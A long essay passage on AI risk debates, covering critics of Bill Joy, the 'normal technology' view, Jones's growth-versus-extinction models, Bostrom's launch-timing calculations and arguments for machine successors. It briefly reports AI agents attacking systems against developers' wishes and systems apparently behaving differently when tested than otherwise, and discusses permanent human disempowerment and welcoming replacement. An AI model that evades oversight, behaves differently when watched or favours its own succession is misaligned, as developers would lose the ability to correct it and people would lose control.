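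Dertouzos was right that speed alone wouldn't be enough, but he underestimated how much it would help. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won an image recognition contest with a neural network, a type of program that was already decades old. They trained it on two graphics chips made for video games. Faster chips had made an old idea work, and researchers later built today's general-purpose models from much larger networks. Brown and Duguid's comparison with a five-year-old had become hard to defend long before AI began settling famous problems in mathematics.

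Recent forecasters have made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

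This is strong evidence against the claim that capable machines are too far off to think about. It is much weaker evidence that they are dangerous, because sales and test scores do not measure whether a system accepts correction. It also does not show that every dramatic forecast was right, since company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Dertouzos also wanted people to stay vigilant and be "ready to stop, when danger is imminent". There is now some evidence for the fear of losing control, because AI agents have attacked real systems against their developers' wishes. By Dertouzos's standard, this fear deserves attention, although he might well have denied that the danger was imminent. Wiener would have added that waiting until danger is imminent works only if people can still react in time.

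### Prophets and the societies that hear them

Brown and Duguid's better argument is that Joy left out how people respond to technology. In the 1950s, enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, and pessimists predicted an apocalypse. Both overlooked the protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours that greatly slowed nuclear power. Genetically modified crops looked unstoppable until consumers began boycotting them. Warnings such as Joy's are part of this process, and some are what Brown and Duguid call "self-unfulfilling prophecies", because people act on them.

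If adaptation works that way, it is a poor reason to dismiss the prophets, because a warning that leads people to prevent harm is not a distraction. Brown and Duguid seem to accept this, since they end by saying that people should be grateful to Joy.

A warning can even prompt scientific research. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes told the British Association that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber demonstrated a practical way to do it in 1909. Crookes is a better example than Thomas Malthus, whom Brown and Duguid chose. The famine Malthus predicted did not happen, largely because farming improved and families became smaller, and his warning probably did little to cause either change.

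But adaptation is sometimes misdirected. Despite the boycotts, American farmers now plant genetically engineered varieties on more than 90% of their soybean land, mostly for animal feed and oil. Opposition has been more effective against golden rice, which contains a source of vitamin A and could help prevent blindness in poor children. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. Joy himself had said the rice was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care.

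Societies also tend to learn from accidents. Nuclear power slowed partly because of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were bad enough to change people's minds, and almost everyone survived to act on what they had learned. The same process should work for displacement, fraud and many failures of AI agents. It can't be relied on for an extinction or a permanent loss of control, because people may have no chance to respond after the first accident. It also depends on people having some power over the institutions they want to change, which gradual disempowerment would take away.

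### The sick

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted nearly everything Joy said about the danger, but asked whether anyone should tell millions of people with cancer that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might misuse the technology. The philosopher Max More was angrier in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), where he described ageing and death as the "serial extinction of humanity", which people overlook because it happens to one person at a time.

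Later events support their case against broad relinquishment. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year. Many of those vaccines depended on genetic engineering, so many more people would have died if the world had given up the whole field in 2000.

It isn't clear that Joy wanted this. He says his main concern about genetic engineering is "narrower", namely that someone could make a plague. A ban on research into deadlier viruses would not have prevented the vaccines. Kurzweil saw that the dispute was about how narrowly people could limit what they gave up. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as an agreement not to build machines that can copy themselves in the wild. More was also willing to accept this where safer alternatives existed.

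More also compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little and might bring an infinite reward. He thought Joy had likewise exaggerated the danger and ignored what people would give up to avoid it. The second criticism is fair, but the comparison is less fair because Pascal's wager works even for a minute probability, whereas Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30%. The 5% that the typical AI researcher gave in 2023 isn't minute either.

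The harm that fear does to the sick is easier to observe than the harm a ban would do. When Anthropic stopped Fable 5 from answering most biology questions, concern about misuse, rather than fear of replacement, crowded out research. Fear of replacement may do its harm earlier, by discouraging gifted students from studying subjects such as mathematics. Science would lose those students even if the forecasts of replacement turned out to be wrong, and nobody knows how many it has lost so far.

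### Would a prohibition fail?

According to More, the chance that the whole world would give up these technologies was "practically zero", and a partial ban would be worse than none because it would disarm responsible people and leave the most dangerous abilities to others. Kurzweil also expected a broad ban to drive research underground. He took comfort from the history of computer viruses. Defences had developed along with the viruses, which kept their harm, by his estimate, to far less than 0.1% of the benefit of networks.

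The biological weapons precedent that Joy cites helps his critics more than he admits. The United States gave up these weapons without conditions, and a treaty banned them in 1972. But Joy's essay doesn't mention that the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly built a huge weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

Even so, imperfect prohibitions can be useful. More wrote that the world had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight countries had them at the time, and only North Korea has acquired them since. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. Other scientists condemned him, a court sent him to prison, and no wave of imitators followed. Joy was right that monitoring is harder when a technology has many commercial uses, and that inspections would take away some of people's privacy.

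Critics have also long objected to banning a tool because of what people do with it. The computer scientist Robert Fano said that nobody would think of banning knives because people can kill with them. His remark appeared in the article just before U.S. News & World Report's interview with Wiener, *Machines Smarter Than Men?* Dertouzos made the same comparison with an axe. The comparison works well for a chatbot used to write a fraudulent email, but less well for an agent that keeps working while its owner is asleep.

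Whether a ban could work doesn't settle whether the fear is a distraction. No one can ban earthquakes, but engineers still have good reason to study them. Two of Joy's sharpest critics, More and Kurzweil, rejected only his remedy and wanted more attention to the danger. More wanted people to put "more thought into means of limiting runaway independent superintelligent AI", and Kurzweil said that he often defended Joy against those who called his scenarios impossible.

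### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who asked whether AI could slow science, make a careful case against alarm in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), which treats AI as transformative in the way electricity was. They and their colleagues also check the industry's more spectacular claims. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that the "single prompt" behind Google's demonstration ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google released neither the code nor the logs. Simple operating systems are also common student projects, so the agents may have copied one. But the researchers accept "mounting evidence" that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

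A post on the same site that May, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, restates the framework in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. It treats jobs and misuse separately. On jobs, it argues that a new ability takes a long time to change the economy, because companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. The risk of misuse, it argues, depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the new ability. Attackers don't have to wait for companies to reorganise, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest heavily in resilience to misuse, meaning defences spread across society.

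Thompson accepts the argument about jobs. But he thinks AI's dangers are abnormal because it develops abilities that even its developers didn't expect, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. The post answers that such measures restrict people before anyone has shown harm, and burden toolmakers because of what criminals do. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading took decades of diplomacy and inspections, and it worked to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to get. The post argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rival states can catch up within months.

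The argument about slow adoption is persuasive for hospitals, courts and most offices, and the Danish evidence on chatbots and earnings fits it well. It is much less so where the work is entirely digital and the results are easy to check. In little more than a year, mathematicians went from doubting that AI could write a paper to taking its help for granted. If AI research is more like mathematics than medicine, AI could improve quickly while the rest of the economy is still rewriting its procedures.

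The exception for attackers also has to cover AI agents. An agent that breaks into a computer doesn't need a company to adopt it first, so slow adoption protects no better against loss of control than against hackers. Resilience might help, since better security would stop both. The normal-technology view is therefore a serious argument about remedies and the pace of job losses, but it gives much less support to the idea that people should stop worrying about control.

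### Harms that are already here

In another modern version of the charge, Ball complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from fraud and deepfakes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics add that predictions of doom are good advertising for AI because they make it sound impressive.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about what the public thinks after reading a headline, but it can't rule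 out that attention to catastrophic risks takes time away from immediate harms in legislatures, or money away from them at foundations with fixed budgets.

The two sets of worries often call for similar work. Outside audits, incident reporting and better computer security would help against both fraudsters and misbehaving AI agents. If AI is part of the reason young workers are struggling to get hired, displacement isn't a far-off worry either. The charge of distraction is most convincing where the remedies differ, as when a government spends its limited time on a treaty about superintelligence and leaves victims of deepfakes without a law they can use.

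### When cures are the distraction

Opponents of the AI companies make the reverse accusation, that the promise to cure cancer distracts from a plan to replace people. Javorsky's comparison of spending on superintelligence with the National Cancer Institute's budget suggests something similar.

If probability is the test, whether the promise of scientific benefits is a distraction depends on which benefit people have in mind. A cure for most cancers within ten years is unlikely, given how long experiments and trials take. A large increase in useful medicines is quite plausible, and calling it a distraction would be as unfair as calling a 5% risk of catastrophe a distraction.

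There is little sign that the scientific promise of advanced computing has kept the public from seeing the risk that machines will replace people. In the May CBS News poll, at least about half of Americans must have thought that the companies were encouraging both scientific progress and the replacement of people.

Crowding out is easier to find in arguments about particular rules. Suppose a legislature is considering limits on general-purpose agents, and a company objects that patients will die, citing AlphaFold and software that reads mammograms. The limits would not apply to either one, so legislators waste any time they spend discussing them. Someone who cites human extinction to oppose a model that only predicts protein shapes makes the same mistake. But if cancer researchers depend on the agents that would be limited, legislators should consider both cancer patients and the people those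 agents might replace.

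## How much risk a research gain can justify

Comparing a new cancer treatment with a chance of extinction requires a common unit. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses well-being, which depends on how much people consume and how long they live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses years of life. Their models put the highest extinction risk worth taking anywhere from 2% to 97%. Simple arithmetic shows that a few assumptions explain most of that range.

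### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate g, say 10% a year, but has a yearly probability d, say 1%, of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it, and the survivors then keep the consumption they have reached. (To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so the "years" really measure how intensively society uses the AI.)

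Let u(c) be the well-being a person gets from consuming c, with death counting as zero. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−dT). Expected well-being is therefore

e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI a little longer puts all of a person's well-being at risk, which costs d × u(c) a year. It also raises consumption by g × c a year, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the well-being from one more dollar. Society should stop when the cost has grown as large as the benefit, which happens when

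u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d

The left side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Dividing by u′(c) turns well-being into dollars, and dividing by c turns dollars into years of consumption. So society should stop once a year of life is worth g/d years of consumption.

In the United States, economists commonly value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 per remaining year, based on what people will pay for safety. Consumption is about $40,000 per person a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If AI brings growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk (g/d) is 10, and society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

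How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c), where c is a multiple of today's consumption. This value reaches ten when ln(c) is 4, or when people are about 55 times as rich as today. At 10% growth, this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the best policy carries about a one-in-three risk of extinction. It raises expected well-being only from 6 to about 6.7.

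If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/d falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures. Nobody can measure the yearly risk well enough to distinguish 1% from 2%, yet that difference determines whether society should run the AI for 40 years or never switch it on.

### Why wealth justifies little risk and health justifies more

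Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than logarithmic utility implies. The parameter γ describes how fast, and is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher when returns diminish faster. When γ is 2, well-being in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and equals 1 today. People today are therefore at 6, and no amount of consumption can take them past 7.

The value of a year of life is then 7c − 1, which reaches ten when consumption has risen by only 57%. That takes 4.5 years and involves a 4% risk. When γ is 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2%. In his slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones explains that people who already live well need more years to enjoy what they have, not a fourth flat-screen television.

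Jones also has a version in which society decides once, the danger comes all at once, and the alternative to AI is ordinary growth of 2% a year. It gives these risk cutoffs:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

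When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7% risk. It would raise well-being from 6 to 7, which by itself would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%, but ordinary growth would eventually deliver about half of that gain without any danger from AI.

Better health has a much larger effect because the value of longer lives isn't capped the way the value of extra consumption is. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year without AI, which gives a life expectancy of 100, and that AI could cut this to 0.5%. He also discounts the future by 1% a year. A life is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years, without AI and 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years, with it. If x is the risk, going ahead is better when (1 − x) × 67 is more than 50, so x can be as high as 25%. The extra consumption adds the remaining few percentage points.

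This is a strong argument against justifying dangerous AI by economic growth alone, at least in rich countries. It is also why so much of the dispute is about medicine. According to Stanford GSB Insights (2024), Jones cautions that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive.

### Surgery instead of roulette

Opponents of superintelligence sometimes compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it instead to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. Bostrom writes that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people already die every day.

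He takes a person-affecting view and counts only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, only about 0.07% of people would die each year, and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

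which holds as long as x is below 97%. If success adds only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the cutoff is 33%. In general, the cutoff is the number of years gained divided by the total number of years people would then have.

| Years gained if AI goes well | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 1,360 | 97% |

Bostrom also allows for life getting better as well as longer. If life became twice as good, the cutoff for a 20-year gain would rise from 33% to 67%.

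The 97% cutoff depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as this year. Bostrom's later calculations often discount the future by 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 years count as about 33 and 40 years count as about 18, so the cutoff falls from 97% to 44%.

### When to launch

Safety research could make a later launch less dangerous, so Bostrom also asks how long people should wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In the first year they remove five percentage points, while about 2.5% of the population dies of other causes, so waiting is worthwhile. Each later year removes less. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is down to about 19%. Waiting another year would then remove just under two points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would have survived the launch.

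Rearranging Bostrom's equation for the best date shows that people should launch when

risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk (about 0.105 in this example). Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also favours a fairly early launch because the work is soon done.

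In the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the level of risk at which it is best to launch doesn't depend on the starting date, so the remaining wait gets shorter as long as safety keeps improving. This answers a worry someone raised in the online discussion of the paper, that people following the model would postpone the launch forever because those alive each year would again conclude that they should wait.

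The table gives the best delay when the remaining risk falls by 10% a year. Each row adds an assumption to the row above.

| Assumptions | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future discounted by 3% a year | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
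| Aversion to risk | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom includes risk aversion because few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. He uses a mild degree of risk aversion, taken from health economics. Before any discounting, a 1,400-year life is then worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year one, although it is 35 times as long.

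Bostrom then supposes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year after that. The best pause is 1.3 years whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%. By then the risk has roughly halved, so if it started at 50%, people launch the system with a 26% chance that it kills everyone. If the finished system would otherwise be ten years away, living people would do better to get it as soon as possible and then pause.

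This advice assumes that nearly all the danger comes at launch. The 2026 incidents are evidence against that, because they happened during testing. A more capable system might do serious harm during the pause meant to make it safe.

Bostrom also models safety tests. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test, so it has about an even chance of passing three in a row. Testing helps in all eight of his scenarios, but by no more than 3.6%. In one, it delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduces the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, good results bring the launch forward by two years and the average risk rises slightly. Tests help only if developers act on the results and the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute's replays are a reason to doubt that systems do behave the same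 way.

In practice nobody can simply choose a launch date, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit a later one, push the work into military programmes, or never end. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, which would make progress more abrupt afterwards. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to pause, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. A critic in the discussion replied that many of these problems describe failed pauses, and that a successful one would avoid them. That is true, but governments can't count on a pause succeeding.

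Society can also pay to reduce the risk. Jones calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. During the COVID pandemic, by his estimate, the United States gave up about 4% of its output to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He ran 10 million simulations with an extinction risk of up to 2% and no value placed on future generations. In 65% of them, it was best to spend at least 1% of national output on making AI safer, but in a third it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. There is therefore a good case for spending even if people place no value on future generations, provided the money can be spent effectively.

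Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends Jones's model to include decisions about pausing. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code, and the corrected version recommends a pause in some cases where the original did not. Bostrom's paper also lists a best delay of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, but a commenter recalculated it as 31.4 years, which matches Bostrom's formula. Neither error undermines the models, but both are good reasons not to base policy on a single figure from a table.

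### Who gains from haste

People have an average of 40 years left, but this varies widely with age. If success added 20 years to everyone's life, an 80-year-old with nine years left could accept a 69% risk, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left could accept only 25%, so the same date can't be best for both.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Many governments and philosophers give extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, and doing so here would shorten the wait. People also care about their families. A grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier launch for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

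The argument would change if life beyond about 70 added little value, because the old would then have little to gain and the young would have much to lose. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but weak evidence about whether they would risk everyone else's.

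In Jones's model, too, poorer people should accept more risk for growth, because each extra dollar does more for them. But he fits the model to American consumption. When γ is 2, the value of a year of life falls to zero at a seventh of the American level, about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less, and they clearly don't consider their lives worthless. The model is therefore a poor guide to how much risk they would accept.

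### How large is the medical gain?

Even curing cancer would be a much smaller gain than the one in Bostrom's headline case. Demographers have estimated that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because most of the people saved would later die of something else. By Bostrom's formula, a gain of three years justifies a risk of about 7%. Jones's cutoffs also fall when the gain is smaller. If AI reduced mortality by a tenth instead of a half, they would be about 10% when γ is 2 and 7% when γ is 3.

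Only a large reduction in ageing justifies risks of tens of percent, and nobody knows whether superintelligence could achieve one. Suppose it had a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and would otherwise add five. Without discounting future years, the highest acceptable risk would be 78%, because the small chance of 1,400 years accounts for most of the expected gain. With Bostrom's 3% discount rate, it would be 11%. People who agree on the medical facts could still disagree about whether to launch it because they discount the future differently.

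Several people in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary and said he had chosen it to illustrate a point. He added that under his fuller models, launching immediately would not be best in all but extreme cases, even if people could live for a billion years.

Others objected that he hadn't estimated how much medicine would improve without superintelligence. If ordinary research, including work with specialised models, would provide ten of the 20 extra years, the choice is between 60 years and 50, and the cutoff falls from 33% to 17%.

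The paper covers the effect of such progress but not its probability. In the scenario where a finished system already exists and has a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. If death rates first fell to the level that superintelligence would bring, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. If people knew that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years at a smaller risk of death than ten years of waiting involves today. Bostrom told his critics that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a later launch worthwhile, but that it had so far been slow.

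Both models also assume that everyone receives the benefits. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, which would justify almost no risk. This is an extreme case, because expensive treatments usually get cheaper, but many people can still miss out on a treatment that works, as happened with the hepatitis C cure.

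The cutoffs for gains like those cancer researchers hope for are therefore around 5% to 10%. The typical AI researcher in the 2023 survey estimated 5%, which is at the bottom of that range, and Irving's estimate of 50% is far above it.

### Future generations and consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Bostrom one of the people who most influenced his thinking about AI, and he was dismayed by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade others that future generations matter. He also accuses Bostrom of making a stirring case for speed while leaving himself able to answer any charge of recklessness by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

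Bostrom states that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he left the impersonal view for later work. In the discussion, he defended studying one moral view at a time as normal practice in philosophy. That is a fair defence of the calculations but a weaker one of the conclusion, where he calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without qualification.

People alive today also care about more than their own life expectancy. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that many people want their children to grow up and humanity to continue. Bostrom replied to similar objections that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who don't exist yet. His critics accepted this but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

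To test how much this matters, a commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, purely selfish people would launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of those years would let them wait 11 years, lowering the risk at launch from about 19% to 6% and still leaving them a life expectancy of more than 1,000 years. This is one of the best objections to Bostrom's conclusion because it keeps his model and adds only a little concern for future generations.

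Jones counts people born later, though at a discount. Giving them almost full weight lowers the cutoff for infinite wealth from 7% to 3% when γ is 2. But if AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to about 91%, largely because the population in his model then grows faster forever.

Both models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people's instincts differ and that respecting them could lower the cutoffs. One of Bostrom's critics argued that if a 97% risk of extinction is acceptable in exchange for 1,400 years of life, so is killing 97% of humanity to give those years to the rest. That would be monstrous, but it would at least leave people to carry on. Bostrom answered that he had shown only that life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk was acceptable. He also said there may be a moral difference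 between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to progress.

The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström points out that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of every person, since that requirement would amount to a ban. They don't have majority support in the United States, where most people think AI is already moving too fast. Bostrom could reply that sick people haven't consented to a delay either. But they would die of an illness that already threatens them, whereas a launch would impose a new danger on billions of people without their consent.

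### Futures in which people survive without power

Neither model counts the harm from most of the ways machines could replace people. Jones assumes that consumption grows for everyone. If the owners of AI took all the growth and other people lost their wages, the growth would not justify any extra risk of death for those other people. His model also omits the value of having useful work or a say in government.

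In Bostrom's basic model, any outcome that leaves people alive and healthy counts as a success. Suppose a superintelligence kept everyone in comfort for 1,400 years but made every important decision itself. Even if people valued that life at only a tenth of their present one, it would be worth 140 of today's years, more than the 40 they could otherwise expect. The calculation would therefore favour permanent disempowerment even if that outcome were certain. Bostrom comes close to this conclusion when he writes that the tolerable probability of a superintelligence with the wrong goals might be as high as 100%, since such a system might not kill everyone.

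That will seem absurd to anyone who regards permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. It could still be the right answer for someone who cares mainly about staying alive, as people who are dying may well do. The calculation can't settle this disagreement, which depends on a judgement about what makes a life worth having.

Some futures could also be worse than death. Several commenters feared that a few powerful people would control superintelligence and keep everyone else in servitude. Others answered that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines did all the work better, to which some replied that people also dominate others because they enjoy it. Suppose such a future would be as bad as the good one would be good, and would last as long. Then the launch would be worthwhile only if the chance of servitude were below about 49%, even if nobody risked being killed.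 Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, but leaving it out treats it as zero, which makes going ahead look safer than it is.

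## Whose loss counts and whether machine successors could make up for it

Cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 16 months if only people alive today count. If everyone who could ever live counts equally, it is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

### Sixteen months or ten million years

The shorter figure comes from counting lives. About 62 million people die each year, and 1% of the world's population is about 82 million. If AI could save everyone who would otherwise die, about as many people would die during a 16-month wait as a one-percentage-point cut in the risk would be expected to save.

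The longer figure comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would lose about 10²³ lives, or more than 10 trillion a second. If computers could simulate people, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

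But a delay only shortens a future that could last billions of years, whereas extinction removes all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, a 1% chance of losing it is as bad as starting it 10 million years late. Bostrom concludes that people who want as many worthwhile lives as possible should put safety before speed whenever the two conflict.

He adds that this advice changes on a person-affecting view, because people alive today can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. He quantified that choice in his surgery calculations of 2026.

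Most people don't seem to think in terms of 10²³ future lives. Matthew Barnett, who posts online as MatthewJBar, cites a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Most respondents saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of humanity than between losing 80% and losing everyone. But more people found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. The survey is therefore better evidence of people's first reactions than of what they would conclude after thinking about it.

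### Would a future full of machines be a loss?

Bostrom's argument assumes that extinction leaves the universe empty. Barnett (2026) replies in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that replacement by machines would not leave it empty. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nothing behind, but AI systems that did so would remain and could build a civilisation and spread across the galaxy. On this view, the loss would fall on the eight billion people now alive and has to be weighed against the lives that AI could save.

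Barnett would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one. A count of lives supports both judgements. The year would cost about 62 million lives and the ten points would save 820 million, while the decade would cost 620 million and the single point would save 82 million. (Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so he has a commercial interest in speed, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.)

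However, he describes Bostrom's argument too narrowly, as one about the end of all intelligent life on Earth. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk also covers anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of that life. Machines that filled the galaxy and did nothing worthwhile there would fit the definition. But Bostrom's larger estimate includes simulated people, so Bostrom has to judge successors by how much their future would be worth and can't dismiss them merely because they run on computers.

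On the impersonal view, even a small shortfall in the value of the machines' future would be an enormous loss. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the machines would be conscious and, if they are, a 50% chance that their future would be as valuable as ours. Suppose also that their future would otherwise be worth nothing. It is then worth a quarter of the human one on average, and cutting the risk of replacement by one percentage point still justifies a delay of 7.5 million years. The justified delay would fall to 16 months only if the two futures were equal in value to within one part in several million.

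The calculation can also favour replacement. If the machines' future would be just 1% better than ours, someone who takes the impersonal view should accept a delay of 100,000 years to make replacement one percentage point more likely. Nobody can estimate the value of a machine civilisation to within 1%, or even to within 50%, which is a good reason not to base policy on the impersonal calculation alone, whichever side it favours.

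### Consciousness and what the machines would do

If the successors have no experiences, nobody will be there to enjoy their civilisation. Bostrom has called such a future "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry is confused because it assumes that biological material has some special quality that computers can't reproduce. But a person can doubt that a particular machine is conscious without thinking that only brains can be, because two programs on the same chip could differ in whatever consciousness depends on.

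The roboticist Hans Moravec had a more specific reason to expect machine consciousness. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he describes a robot that simulates itself and its surroundings slightly faster than real time, so it can foresee a mistake and change its plan. He calls this "a kind of consciousness". Yet a chess program also looks ahead and changes its plan, and few people think it feels anything. Asking the machine wouldn't settle whether it is conscious, because a model that has learned from human writing can describe experiences whether or not it has any.

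Consciousness alone would not be enough for machine successors to make up for the loss of humanity. Conscious machines could be miserable, or spend the energy of a star on something trivial. Developers can't reliably choose the goals of today's much simpler systems, so we have little reason to assume that our successors would pursue something good. If they had killed everyone to replace us, we would have further reason to doubt it.

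Barnett's better argument is that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next 20 or 30 years, so there is no basis for claims about the next billion. If machines will eventually run the world anyway, a delay matters in the long run only if it permanently changes what they do. This is a good objection to delay for its own sake. It is less convincing if people use the time to learn how to give AI systems decent goals, because those goals could last if software copies them exactly and early systems design later ones. Nobody knows whether they would last, but the long-term effect of human extinction is easy to predict, because if everyone dies there will still be no people a thousand years later.

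### The case for welcoming succession

Some people would be proud to have machine successors. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted a world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but insisted this was "not oblivion". In a 1995 *Wired* interview quoted by Elon University, he said robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents.

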